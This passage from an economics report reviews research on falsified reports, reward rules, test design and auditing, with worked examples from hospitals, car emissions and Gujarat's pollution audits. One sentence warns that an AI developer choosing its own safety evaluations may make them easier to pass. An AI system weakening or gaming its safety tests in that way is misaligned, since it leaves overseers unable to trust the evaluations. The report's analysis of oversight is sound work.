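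At the fixed point, the overseer makes the best possible use of the reports it receives, but a lower weight would improve the reports themselves. If it lowers the weight to 0.6, parties falsify less and their reports reveal more about true performance. The weight that best fits these new reports is about 0.75, so the overseer doesn't use all the information in them. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always below the fixed point if the weights are positive. For any given set of reports, setting the weight slightly below the best fit hardly affects the accuracy of the decision, but the reports improve in proportion to the reduction.

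The paper's worked example sets *m* to 1 and assumes that true performance and gaming ability are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. The fixed point is then 0.68 and the best weight is 0.59. From the paper's formula for the loss, we can calculate that the average squared error at the fixed point is 0.317, all of it due to uninformative reports. At the best weight, that part falls to 0.258, and deliberately underusing the reports adds 0.031, for a total of 0.289. With the original weight of 1, the error would be 1.0 even after the overseer subtracted the average amount of falsification, which is no better than ignoring the reports. Most of the improvement comes from refitting the rule to reports made while the reward was in force. Lowering the weight further, from 0.68 to 0.59, cuts the remaining error by about 9 percent.

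If gaming ability is unrelated to true performance, the best weight is at least about 79 percent of the fixed point, however manipulable the indicator is. The gain from using the best weight instead of the fixed point can be much larger if the worst performers are also the best at falsifying. Frankel and Kartik think this pattern is plausible among online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. In the most extreme case, the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the reports, while the best weight gives almost perfect decisions.

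This is another form of the commitment problem, because the overseer has to resist returning to the better-fitting weight. The overseer also needs enough influence to change the party's behaviour. If a hospital reports the same figure to many insurers, a single insurer that gives the figure less weight makes slightly worse decisions and barely affects how much the hospital falsifies. For this reason, Frankel and Kartik expect competitive markets to settle at the fixed point, and they suggest that government intervention could make decisions more accurate.

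The case for a flatter rule weakens or reverses if the overseer values what γ measures. A college may want students who are good at preparing for tests, because the same skill helps them later. If *m* is 1 and the two traits are unrelated, the best rule is steeper than the fixed point once test preparation has more than about 38 percent of the weight in the college's goal. The conclusion may also reverse if the overseer wants to encourage the behaviour that raises the report, for example because it is useful effort. But an overseer that cares about the resources parties waste on falsifying has a further reason to flatten the rule.

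Frankel and Kartik compare only linear rules, in which each extra point on the report changes the decision by the same amount. In their slides on the paper (2020), they acknowledge that other rules can typically do better, but linear ones are simpler and easier to commit to.

### Combining several indicators

Overseers usually have more than one indicator, and some are easier to falsify than others. Frankel and Kartik suggest flattening the rule more for those that are easier to falsify. For example, borrowers can lower the share of their available credit in use by spreading their spending over several cards. If the length of their credit history is harder to manipulate, a credit score should rely relatively more on that.

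*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) works out how to weight several indicators when each party has a true level of each indicator and its own ability to distort it. If the errors in the indicators are unrelated, an indicator should get more weight when its true level is a more accurate guide to quality and when parties differ less in their ability to distort it. An indicator that everyone inflates equally is therefore less of a problem than one that only a few parties know how to inflate.

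Ball also compares three degrees of commitment. An overseer without commitment sees every indicator and makes the decision that fits them best. An overseer with full commitment fixes in advance how its decision will depend on the indicators. In the intermediate case, which is roughly how credit scores work, a separate body commits to a formula for combining the indicators into a single score and shows the overseer only that score.

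To discourage distortion, the score gives some indicators less weight than the data would justify. It gives others more, so that it is still correct on average. The overseer knows this but can't undo it without seeing the separate indicators, so it can do no better than follow the score. Hiding the indicators from the overseer therefore makes the decision more accurate.

In Ball's running example, two indicators would be equally informative if nobody distorted them, but parties' ability to distort the second varies twice as much. The table shows the solution to his equations for this case. With honest reports, the average squared error would be 0.333.

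| Rule | Weight on indicator 1 | Weight on indicator 2 | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores distortion | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.395 |
| Best fit to distorted data, no commitment | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.377 |
| Score only | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.376 |
| Full commitment | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.375 |

Giving more weight to the indicator whose distortion varies less matters more here than commitment does. Hiding the separate indicators improves accuracy by less than half a percent, which would hardly justify stopping patients from seeing a hospital's infection rate separately from its waiting times. The benefit of hiding them depends on the numbers used, and disappears if distortion weakens all the indicators equally.

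Ball points out that keeping a score's formula secret could help if it made distortion less rewarding for everyone. But parties that guess differently about the formula would also distort their figures differently, which makes the score less accurate. Choosing the formula's weights at random doesn't help in his model, although it might if parties disliked risk.

### Quality that no indicator measures

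Ball's overseer wants accurate predictions and doesn't try to influence effort. An overseer that wants to influence effort also has to consider work that no indicator covers. For example, a doctor can prove that a diabetic patient had a blood test, but not that the patient understood the explanation of the disease. Kaarbøe and Siciliani (2008), in *Multitasking, Quality and Pay for Performance*, ask how much a purchaser should pay for the aspects of quality that a court could verify when it couldn't verify others. The provider in their model cares somewhat about patients, so it supplies some unverifiable quality without being paid for it.

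The best price for a unit of measured quality is

its value to patients + (value of a unit of unmeasured quality) × (change in unmeasured quality ÷ change in measured quality).

The ratio at the end compares how measured and unmeasured quality respond to a higher price. It is negative if the two are *substitutes*, for instance because they compete for the doctor's time, and the price should then usually be below the value of measured quality. If unmeasured quality matters enough and falls steeply enough, the best price is zero. The ratio is positive if the two are *complements*, meaning that doing more of one makes the other easier. The purchaser should then pay more than the measured quality is worth, because the higher price also raises unmeasured quality.

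Kaarbøe and Siciliani also find an exception. A weak reward protects unmeasured quality only if the provider would supply a worthwhile amount of it unpaid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of either kind of quality is worth 2, and that each unit of measured quality raises the cost of the next unit of unmeasured quality by 0.5. The provider's cost of each kind of quality otherwise rises as effort costs do in the illustrative model. If the provider gives patients' benefit 80 percent of the weight it gives money, the best price is 1. Paying the full 2 would drive unmeasured quality to zero. If that weight is only 10 percent, the provider supplies little unmeasured quality at any price, so the purchaser does best to pay the full 2 and lose that small amount.

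Paying doctors for some tasks may lead them to neglect others, a problem usually called *multitasking*. Since 2004, England's Quality and Outcomes Framework has paid family doctors for tasks such as measuring blood pressure, and the payments could reach about 20 percent of a practice's budget. Before it began, nearly a third of doctors in a national survey expected care for patients with acute illnesses to suffer, but fewer believed afterwards that it had. Sutton and colleagues, whose results Kaarbøe and Siciliani cite, examined the records of 315 practices from 2000 to 2006. For the patient groups that the scheme targeted, doctors also recorded more of the health factors they were not paid to record, by 10.9 percentage points. *Multitasking two part contracts and bunching an application to doctors tasks* (2025) also finds that several of the doctors' tasks were complements in 2011.

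This evidence counts against the claim that paying for some tasks must crowd out the rest, but it covers only certain kinds of work. A doctor who is already checking a diabetic patient's blood pressure can ask about alcohol in the same appointment. Patients with an acute illness need a separate appointment, and the evidence about them is the opinion of doctors who were paid under the scheme. The 2025 paper analyses tasks that the scheme rewarded, so it can't show directly what happened to unrewarded work.

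Kaarbøe and Siciliani also assume that measured quality is verifiable, which rules out falsification. A doctor who measures a patient's blood pressure may notice other problems while the patient is in the room, but inventing the reading gives the doctor no chance to do so. So the easier an indicator is to falsify, the less an overseer can count on such benefits to justify a strong reward.

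## What happens when the reporting party also designs the test?

An audit that compares a report with a test result can't help much if the test was unlikely to find a problem, as when a hospital takes few blood samples. The models so far take the test as given. If the reporting party chooses the test, more auditing can lead it to choose a worse one.

### The order of events

Alonso and Câmara (2023), in *Organizing Data Analytics*, consider a manager (the reporting party) who has developed a new product and wants head office (the overseer) to adopt it, whether or not it is better than the existing one. Head office wants the product only if it is better.

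The overseer first sets the probability that an audit will be conclusive and influences the cost of falsifying a result, for instance through data security. The manager then designs a test. They might try the product on a balanced sample of customers, or only on city dwellers, who are more likely to prefer it. The overseer sees the design but can't change it.

The manager runs the test, sees the result in private, and learns how much it would cost to falsify. They either report the truth or pay that cost and report something else. If the audit is conclusive, the overseer learns the true result; otherwise it has only the report. The overseer then decides whether to adopt the product.

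In the terms used so far, the probability of a conclusive audit is roughly audit intensity times detection probability, *a·d*. Auditing is free in this model, so the overseer has no reason to limit it. Even a conclusive audit reveals only the actual test result, which may provide little information about the product.

Alonso and Câmara show that the manager can't do better than a pass/fail test that every good product passes. The only choice left is how many bad products also pass. The overseer wants none of them to pass, and the manager wants as many as possible to pass, as long as a pass still persuades the overseer.

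### Perfect audits and worthless tests

Suppose the product has a 30 percent chance of being good, and the overseer adopts it only if that chance is at least 50 percent. Without a test, the overseer rejects it. If every audit is conclusive, falsification is pointless, so the manager relies on the design of the test instead.

Of 100 such products, 30 are good and pass. A pass remains persuasive as long as at least half of the products that pass are good, so the manager can let 30 of the 70 bad ones pass as well, or 43 percent. In general, with a prior probability *p* that the product is good and a threshold *q*, the share of bad products that pass is

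[p/(1 − p)] ÷ [q/(1 − q)].

The test therefore passes 60 of every 100 products, 30 good and 30 bad, which leaves the overseer indifferent between adopting and rejecting a product that passes. It adopts all 60 but does no better than if it had rejected all 100, so the reports are useless to it even though they are all true.

If someone else had designed the test, perfect auditing would be best, because it would remove falsification and leave the test unchanged. If no bad product could pass the test, the overseer would adopt only the 30 good products.

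### How doubt improves the test

Now suppose that a manager whose product fails has a 43 percent chance of being able to falsify the result for free, and otherwise finds falsification too expensive. When designing the test, the manager doesn't know which will be true.

If the test is accurate, 30 good products pass and 70 bad ones fail, but managers report 30 of the failures as passes. An unaudited pass is then just persuasive enough for the overseer to accept it. If the test is as lax as in the previous example, 60 products pass, and a pass is barely persuasive even when every report is honest. If the overseer accepted unaudited passes, managers would report some of the 40 failures as passes, and a pass would no longer be persuasive. The overseer therefore adopts only products whose passes have been confirmed by an audit.

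The table applies Alonso and Câmara's solution to 100 products. Because the threshold is 50 percent, adopting a bad product harms the overseer as much as adopting a good one helps, so the last column measures the overseer's benefit.

| Chance that an audit is conclusive | Adopted after an accurate test | Adopted after a lax test | Test the manager prefers | Good minus bad products adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
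| 50% | 45 | 30 | Accurate | 15 |
| 67% | 40 | 40 | Either | 20 if accurate |
| 80% | 36 | 48 | Lax | 0 |
| 100% | 30 | 60 | Lax | 0 |

More auditing exposes more false passes, which makes an accurate test less attractive to the manager. It also confirms more genuine passes, which a lax test produces in greater number. Alonso and Câmara prove that, for any given pattern of falsification costs, raising the chance of a conclusive audit never leads the manager to choose a more informative test.

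When the overseer can also shape the falsification costs, the best chance of a conclusive audit is 1/(2 − *q*), which is 67 percent here and doesn't depend on the prior. The manager then chooses a fully accurate test, and the overseer gets two-thirds of what it would gain from knowing the truth about every product.

This result requires the cost of falsification to be low enough. If the cost were always prohibitive, the overseer would believe every report, and the manager could safely return to the lax test. Imperfect auditing has an advantage if and only if there is some imperfect level of auditing at which the manager strictly prefers a more informative test to the laxest persuasive one.

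The overseer also has to keep a promise not to audit too much once it has seen the design. At that point the test is fixed, and a perfect audit would remove all the falsification. But a manager who expects a perfect audit will design a lax test. This is the opposite of the overseer's earlier difficulty, which was carrying out the audits it had promised.

Alonso and Câmara suggest using two separate audits. In the example, falsifying would be free for everyone, but an internal team would correct 57 percent of false reports without telling the overseer which ones. An external audit would then be conclusive two-thirds of the time. If the overseer learned what the internal team had found, the manager would go back to the lax test. Alonso and Câmara cite evidence from China that requiring firms to disclose audits of their internal controls can make financial information worse. This fits their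 argument, although disclosure could have this effect for other reasons.

Regulators should be cautious about using this model to justify tolerating false reports. It assumes that the overseer can't commit to rejecting products that pass a lax test. An overseer that could publish a minimum standard for tests and refuse anything below it could demand an accurate test and audit every result. The model also leaves out any harm from falsification beyond bad decisions. When the overseer has more than two options, such as expanding, keeping or shrinking a product line, less auditing can make the test less informative.

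The argument is more useful as a warning to overseers who audit reports but don't control the tests, as can happen when an AI developer chooses its own safety evaluations. If reports become more accurate, these overseers should check whether the tests have become easier.

### Separating design from reporting

The overseer can also give the two tasks to different people. If the designer is unbiased, they choose an accurate test and the overseer audits every result. But outsiders may not know enough about the business to design a useful test. Companies therefore often bring in staff from the business unit, who probably want the product adopted as much as the manager does.

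Alonso and Câmara find that separation helps even then. A manager who does both jobs knows that an accurate test will produce more failures, which they may end up paying to falsify. A laxer test saves some of that expense. A separate designer with the same bias doesn't pay for falsification, so they are willing to choose a more accurate test.

We can calculate the size of this effect from their formulas if we assume the cost of falsifying is equally likely to take any value between zero and the value of an adoption. Suppose also that half of all audits are conclusive, and that the prior and threshold are as before. Then 19 percent of bad products pass the test when the manager does both jobs, compared with 1 percent when there is a separate designer. Having a separate designer also raises the overseer's benefit, measured as in the table, from about 8 to 15.

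Separating the two roles makes no difference in the earlier example, where managers falsify only when it is free. It also works only if the designer is not harmed when the manager has to falsify a result. A designer whose bonus or reputation suffers would choose much the same test as the manager.

### When the overseer designs the test

An overseer that designs its own test still has to consider what the reporting party will feed into it. Car manufacturers, for example, have installed software that reduces emissions only during tests. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study how to design a test when the party can secretly falsify its input at a cost. The test may approve some readings only with a certain probability.

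In an invented example, the legal limit for emissions is 100, and cars are equally common at every level from 90 to 130. The overseer gains more from approving a car the further it is below the limit, and loses more the further it is above. Manufacturers can falsely lower a car's reading at a constant cost per unit, and an approval is worth enough to them to justify lowering it by up to 10 units.

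The obvious test approves every reading of 100 or less. Manufacturers then falsify the readings of all cars that emit between 100 and 110, so the test approves them along with the cleaner cars. The approved cars' emissions average exactly 100, so the overseer gains nothing from the test.

The overseer does much better by requiring a reading of 90. Approval is worth the cost of reaching 90 if a car truly emits 100 or less, but not if it emits more. The test therefore approves every car that meets the legal limit and rejects all others. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this *productive falsification*, because the overseer gets the right result only if manufacturers of compliant cars falsify their readings. In their model, the best outcome requires productive falsification.

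When readings are easier to falsify, requiring a reading of 90 no longer keeps out every dirty car, and the overseer can't set a stricter standard if no reading can be lower than 90. It then has to give some honestly reported cars above the limit a chance of approval. Suppose it is worth falsifying a reading by up to 20 units to get a car approved. Lowering a reading from 105 to 90 would use up three-quarters of the value of an approval, so the test has to approve an honest reading of 105 with a probability of 25 percent to make falsifying pointless. If falsifying is easier still, the overseer has to make approval uncertain even for the cleanest cars, because otherwise it would have to give very dirty cars a chance too.

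The next table applies their solution to this example. The last column is the number of approvals per 100 cars minus what manufacturers spend on falsifying, measured in approvals. It would be 25 if nobody could falsify.

| Most units worth falsifying | Reading required for the best chance | Chance of approval at that reading | Overseer's gain, as a share of the gain from perfect decisions | Manufacturers' net gain |
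| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 90 | 50% | 42% | 12.5 |
| 20 | 90 | 100% | 83% | 25 |
| 15 | 90 | 100% | 97% | 19 |
| 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% | 12.5 |
| 5 | 95 | 100% | 100% | 19 |

Raising the cost of falsification helps the overseer until its decisions are perfect, but the effect on manufacturers changes direction twice. When the cost is very low, raising it helps manufacturers because the overseer can approve cars with more confidence. In the middle of the range, raising it hurts them because the overseer can give dirty cars a smaller chance of approval. When the cost is high, raising it helps them again because the overseer can move the required reading closer to the legal limit, which leaves compliant manufacturers with less to falsify.

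In the fourth row, the overseer makes no mistakes, but manufacturers lose half of what they would gain if nobody could falsify. An overseer that judged the test only by whether its own decisions were correct would overlook this loss. The overseer also has to know the cost of falsifying fairly well, because some compliant cars will fail if it requires too low a reading.

### When falsification is visible in the totals

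So far, the overseer could not see how much manufacturers falsify. But it can sometimes tell how common falsification is without knowing which reports are false. The cluster of German birth weights below 1,500 grams, for example, showed that many entries were wrong, but not which ones. *Test Design under Falsification* (Skreta and Perez-Richet, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, notes that the overall distribution of test results can reveal how common falsification is.

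A fully accurate pass/fail test still does badly if the party can make bad products look good before they are tested. Suppose there are again 100 products, 30 of them good, and the threshold is still 50 percent. If falsifying a product costs less than an approval is worth, the party does it for 30 of the 70 bad ones. The overseer knows that only half of the products that pass are good, but this is just enough to meet the threshold, so it accepts them. As with the lax test, 60 products are approved and the overseer gains nothing.

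Adding a middle grade improves the outcome even if falsification is free. The test gives the top grade to 20 of the good products and the middle grade to the other 10. It also gives the middle grade to 10 bad products and fails the other 60. If the inputs are honest, the overseer accepts both grades and approves 40 products. The middle grade is only just acceptable, so any falsification would add too many bad products to it and the overseer would stop accepting it. The party's best attempt at falsification would win more top grades but lose approval for every product with a middle grade. The total would still be 40 approvals, so the party has no reason to falsify.

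In this scheme the overseer approves 30 good products and 10 bad ones. Perez-Richet and Skreta's formula implies that a test with a continuous range of grades would cut bad approvals to about 7. They prove that if there are only two types of product and the overseer can see how much falsification there is, the best test always gives the overseer at least half the value of perfect information. If falsification is free and the overseer can't see it, the overseer can't learn anything from any test.

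### Rules that make honesty worthwhile

An overseer may not want a system that relies on compliant parties to falsify their scores. Organ donation fell by 20 to 40 percent after people discovered that doctors had manipulated the German waiting list for liver transplants, according to research cited in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2026). That paper looks for the best rule under which nobody gains by falsifying. Under such a rule, the chance of approval can't rise from one score to another by more than the cost of falsifying the first score into the second.

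In the emissions example, if an approval is worth 10 units of falsification, the chance of approval can rise by at most 10 percentage points per unit. The best such rule approves readings of 95 or less and rejects readings of 105 or more. In between, the chance of approval rises steadily as the reading falls, and it is 50 percent at the legal limit. This resembles the flatter reward rules discussed earlier, but here the flatter rule removes falsification entirely.

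The overseer's gain falls from 100 to 92 percent of what perfect decisions would bring, while the manufacturers' net gain doubles from 12.5 to 25. The paper finds that when falsification has increasing returns to scale, parties are better off under the honest rule whatever their true score. The honest rule can also be the best overall if the overseer gives enough weight to what parties spend on falsifying or to the damage falsification does to others. This is more likely when falsifying is expensive and the score is only loosely related to what the overseer values.

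Approving cars partly by lottery would be hard to defend, and two identical hospitals might object if only one received a licence. If the reward can be divided, the overseer could vary its size instead.

### Several tests

Many reporting parties have to pass more than one test, and the overseer can give the tests at the same time or one after another. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) compares these procedures when the overseer has two criteria and its first priority is never to accept an unqualified party. The best procedure depends on whether parties respond by falsifying or by actually improving.

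If parties falsify, the overseer should make the tests stricter than its true criteria and hold them one at a time in a fixed order. Separate tests are easier to cheat, because a party can adjust its figures for the first test and then change them again for the second. This is useful because the strict tests would otherwise exclude some qualified parties, and more of these can now falsify their way through. As in the emissions example, their falsification corrects for a standard that is too strict. The overseer has to make the tests strict enough that no unqualified party finds it worthwhile to do the same.

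If parties really improve, the overseer should set the tests at its true criteria and hold them at the same time. Otherwise, a bank could buy liquid assets before a liquidity test and sell them before a test of its debts, without ever meeting both requirements at once. Under mild conditions, holding the tests one at a time in a secret random order works equally well, because the bank then prefers to meet both requirements from the start.

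These results assume that the cost of changing a figure grows with the size of the change, and that costs add up when a party changes its figures twice. The overseer would face a harder choice if parties could improve their performance as well as falsify their figures. For example, holding two hospital inspections on the same day makes it harder to move staff from one ward to another between visits. But if the inspectors also apply a deliberately overstrict standard, good hospitals have to spend more to pass.

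## What changes when the auditor errs or has a stake in the result?

Even a well-designed test needs an auditor to check the reported results, and the auditor can fail to catch a fraud. In 2003 the auditing firm Grant Thornton accepted a copy of a forged fax as proof that a subsidiary of the Italian food company Parmalat had almost €4 billion in credit and cash, a sum equal to 36 percent of Parmalat's debt (Pagano and Immordino, 2008, *Corporate Fraud, Governance and Auditing*). Auditors can overlook a fraud by mistake or because they gain from overlooking it, and an overseer needs different remedies for the two.

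### Missed falsification

The table applies the audit formula derived earlier for this report's illustrative model to auditors with different detection probabilities *d*. It uses the invented values *b* = 1, *k* = 1, *h* = 0.5, *c* = 0.8 and *f* = 2, where *f* is the penalty per false unit.

| Detection probability *d* | Audit cost of preventing one false unit | Best audit intensity | Falsification | Total loss |
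| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 50% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 66% | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 28% | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A weaker auditor deters less falsification per audit, so each false unit costs more to prevent (second column). The benefit of preventing a unit is 1.5 when nobody audits and the party falsifies a full unit, and it falls to 0.5 as falsification approaches zero. A perfect auditor can prevent a false unit for 0.40, which is always less than the benefit, so the overseer stops all falsification. At a detection probability of 0.25, preventing even the most harmful unit costs more than the damage it would cause, so the overseer should not audit.

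Between these extremes, the audit rate rises and then falls as the auditor gets worse at detecting falsification, just as it does when fines shrink. At first the overseer compensates for weaker audits by auditing more often. Once the detection probability drops to about one half, the overseer does better by auditing less and accepting more falsification.

The loss depends on the cost of an audit and its effective sanction only through their ratio. If the overseer has enough reports to audit, an auditor who is twice as likely to find falsification is therefore worth exactly twice the fee, because half as many audits provide the same deterrence. An overseer that buys the cheapest audits may pay more for each false unit it prevents.

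*Government Audits* (Cuneo, Leder-Luis and Vannutelli, 2023) finds a similar rise and fall in the value of auditing public bodies as states get stronger. In its model, an audit is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected recovery, which is the probability of abuse times the probability that the government can punish it times the sum the government then recovers. Audits are most valuable in states of intermediate strength, because weak states have plenty of abuse but can't punish it, and strong states have little abuse to find.

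Most of the studies they review come from middle-income countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, and generally find that audits help. Their own evidence comes from American cities, which must be audited if they receive more than a certain amount of federal money. Crossing the threshold made an audit 20 percent more likely but had no effect on the cities' revenues, taxes or administrative spending. This is only indirect evidence about false reports, which might change without affecting a city's finances. The model also leaves out deterrence, so it probably understates the value of having some audits.

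### Wrongful findings

An auditor can also find falsification in an honest report, for example by misreading a patient's notes. Let φ be the probability that an audit of an honest report does this. If *F* is the fine for a lie that brings a gain *G*, an honest party now expects to pay *a·*φ*·F* and a liar expects to pay *a·d·F*. Lying adds only the difference to the expected fine, so the threat of an audit deters it when

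a(d − φ)F ≥ G.

Suppose *G* = 0.5, *F* = 2, *d* = 0.8 and φ = 0.1. The overseer has to audit 0.5/(0.7 × 2), or 36 percent, of reports. Without wrongful findings, 31 percent would be enough. Each honest party expects to lose 0.36 × 0.1 × 2, or about 0.07, which is a seventh of what a liar could gain. If auditors were as likely to accuse honest parties as dishonest ones, no fine would deter lying.

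When deterrence works completely, no one files a false report, so every fine falls on an honest party. Even if one report in ten is false, an auditor that catches 80% of false reports and wrongly flags 10% of true ones will produce, on average, 8 correct findings and 9 wrongful ones per 100 audits. An overseer that counted each finding as an auditing success would be wrong about more than half of them.

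Wrongful findings also weaken Becker's case for rare audits and very large fines. If the overseer doubles the fine and halves the audits, half as many honest parties pay a fine twice as large. The total harm to honest parties rises if doubling a fine more than doubles the damage it does. For example, a hospital might pay a small fine from its reserves but have to close a ward to pay a large one.

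Suppose that an audit costs 0.2 and that a wrongful fine of *F* does damage of *F*²/2, so doubling the fine quadruples the damage. The table uses the lowest audit rate that deters lying at each fine.

| Fine *F* | Audit rate | Honest parties fined | Cost of audits | Damage from wrongful fines | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 71% | 7.1% | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 36% | 3.6% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
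| 4 | 18% | 1.8% | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 9% | 0.9% | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The best fine is 2. The general formula is the square root of 2*c*/φ, so the best fine rises without limit as wrongful findings disappear, which is Becker's case. Raising φ from 0.1 to 0.2 would lower the best fine to about 1.4. The exact figures depend on the assumed damage, but the best fine is finite whenever the damage grows faster than the fine.

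An overseer can also require stronger evidence before imposing a fine. This lets more liars escape, but it may protect honest parties much more. If a stricter standard reduced *d* from 0.8 to 0.6 and φ from 0.1 to 0.02, the overseer would have to audit 43 percent of reports instead of 36, but the expected wrongful fine would fall from 0.07 to less than 0.02.

### Auditors who can be bought

An auditor who finds a lie may not report it. A party that faces a fine of 2 gains from paying the auditor anything less than 2 to keep quiet. If they agree on a bribe of half the fine, the party's real penalty is 1. The overseer in the example above would then have to audit 71 percent of reports rather than 36 percent.

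The overseer can counter a bribe by rewarding auditors for what they find. Suzuki (2011), in *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing*, calculates how large the reward must be. Secret payments are hard to arrange and lose some of their value in the transfer, so the overseer only has to match what the bribe is worth to the auditor. If the briber pays 2 and the auditor values it at 1.2, a reward of 1.2 is enough.

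Heavier penalties have another disadvantage when the auditor can be bribed. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, consider shareholders who use an auditor's report in their contract with a manager. If they raise the manager's punishment, the manager can offer the auditor a larger bribe, and collusion becomes more expensive to prevent. The shareholders therefore shouldn't aim for maximum deterrence, even if punishments have no limit and audits are free. This result holds even if nobody is risk-averse.

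In one model, internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors cost money and never collude. The best contract may send in external auditors at random. Auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager can lose enough when they report it.

According to Pagano and Immordino, collusion can arise in this model only when the auditor makes a mistake, and an auditor who made none would give the shareholders the best possible outcome. In their own model, however, a manager bribes an auditor who has correctly found that the company should close, so better detection alone wouldn't prevent collusion.

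Pagano and Immordino find that auditors who can be bribed are worth hiring only when the law limits managers' private gains to a middle range. Managers who can take a great deal from the company will bribe the auditor anyway, and those who can take very little have no reason to lie. Stricter penalties for disloyal auditors widen the range in which auditing is useful.

Tolerating some bribery may also be cheaper than preventing it. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, point out that an overseer who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to reward both for refusing bribes. Suppose one auditor in ten is dishonest. Nine out of ten rewards then go to people who would have reported the lie without one. If the overseer drops the rewards, the dishonest auditors take bribes, but the detection probability in the example falls only from 0.8 to 0.72. Ignoring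 wrongful findings, the overseer could make up for this by auditing 35 percent of reports instead of 31.

An auditor who is rewarded for findings could also earn the reward by accusing honest parties. Suzuki rules this out by assuming that nobody can fake the evidence. Where the evidence is a matter of judgement, as with many diagnoses, a reward for each finding could raise φ. Paying auditors for accuracy avoids this problem, but the overseer then needs another way to learn the truth.

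### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor can have a stake in the result without taking a bribe. In many industries the audited party chooses and pays its auditor, who may lose the client by reporting bad news. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a way to reduce this conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat.

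Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who measures pollution on three visits a year and reports to the state regulator. The rules already threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their licence and barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors were apparently skipping many measurements.

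The experiment covered 473 plants and ran for two years. In a randomly selected half, the researchers changed the arrangement in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these *backchecks*. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

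Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of the plants that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This made it possible to compare reports with independent measurements in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the backchecks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the backcheck readings. As with the German birth weights, the false figures clustered on the convenient side of a threshold. Auditors also reported too few very clean plants, perhaps because inventing a figure just below the limit was cheaper than measuring a low one. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

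The reforms cut these false reports by about 80 percent, but auditors still reported more particle readings just below the limit than the backchecks found. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement wasn't simply due to more honest firms joining the scheme.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The reduction was clear for water pollution but small and statistically insignificant for air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was also insignificant. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely.

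The size of this effect is less certain than the change in reporting. The estimate depends partly on a few plants under the old rules that had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings are genuine because the same plants had poor records and high levels of other pollutants.

Unlike in the illustrative model, better audits led to more true effort. Plants could avoid punishment either by cleaning up or by getting a false report, so cleaning up became more attractive once false reports were harder to obtain. This required a regulator willing to act on bad readings, and in the year before the experiment the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants.

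The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed. Duflo and colleagues expected their effects to depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some backchecks. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

The timing offers some evidence that accuracy pay changed what auditors reported. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. It did not jump at the other plants. Another change at the same time could explain this, so the evidence is weaker than the comparison between the randomly selected groups. The results also come from one heavily industrial state, where everyone involved already agreed that the old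 audits were unreliable.

### Audits that discourage better procedures

Even honest auditors can do harm if they check some procedures more closely than others. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) studies audits of public purchasing in Chile, where hospitals, schools and ministries can hold an auction open to any qualified firm or, under certain conditions, contract directly with a supplier. The government was promoting auctions because they are more transparent and competitive, and the national comptroller expected its audits to help.

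The comptroller chose whom to audit partly by a secret score. Organisations just above a cutoff in the score were about 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited than similar ones just below it. They spent 7 to 9 percentage points less of their purchasing budget through auctions and 6 to 8 points more through direct contracts. They justified over half of the additional direct contracts as emergencies, which are hard for an auditor to disprove later.

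The audit checklist is one possible explanation. In a further set of audits, the comptroller recorded every check, with an average of about 51 for auctions and 19 for direct contracts. Auditors found an average of 1.8 infractions in a direct contract and 2.7 more in an auction, and they were twice as likely to call for a formal investigation of an auction. These differences hardly changed when the researchers accounted for the product and the size of the purchase. Most of them arose in awarding the contract, where the two procedures differ, rather than in carrying it out. The sample was small, with 105 contracts.

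Suppose a careful official faces a 2 percent chance that each check will reveal a mistake. Then 19 checks will reveal at least one mistake about a third of the time, and 51 checks almost two-thirds of the time. The official can reduce this risk by choosing the shorter procedure, without becoming any more careful.

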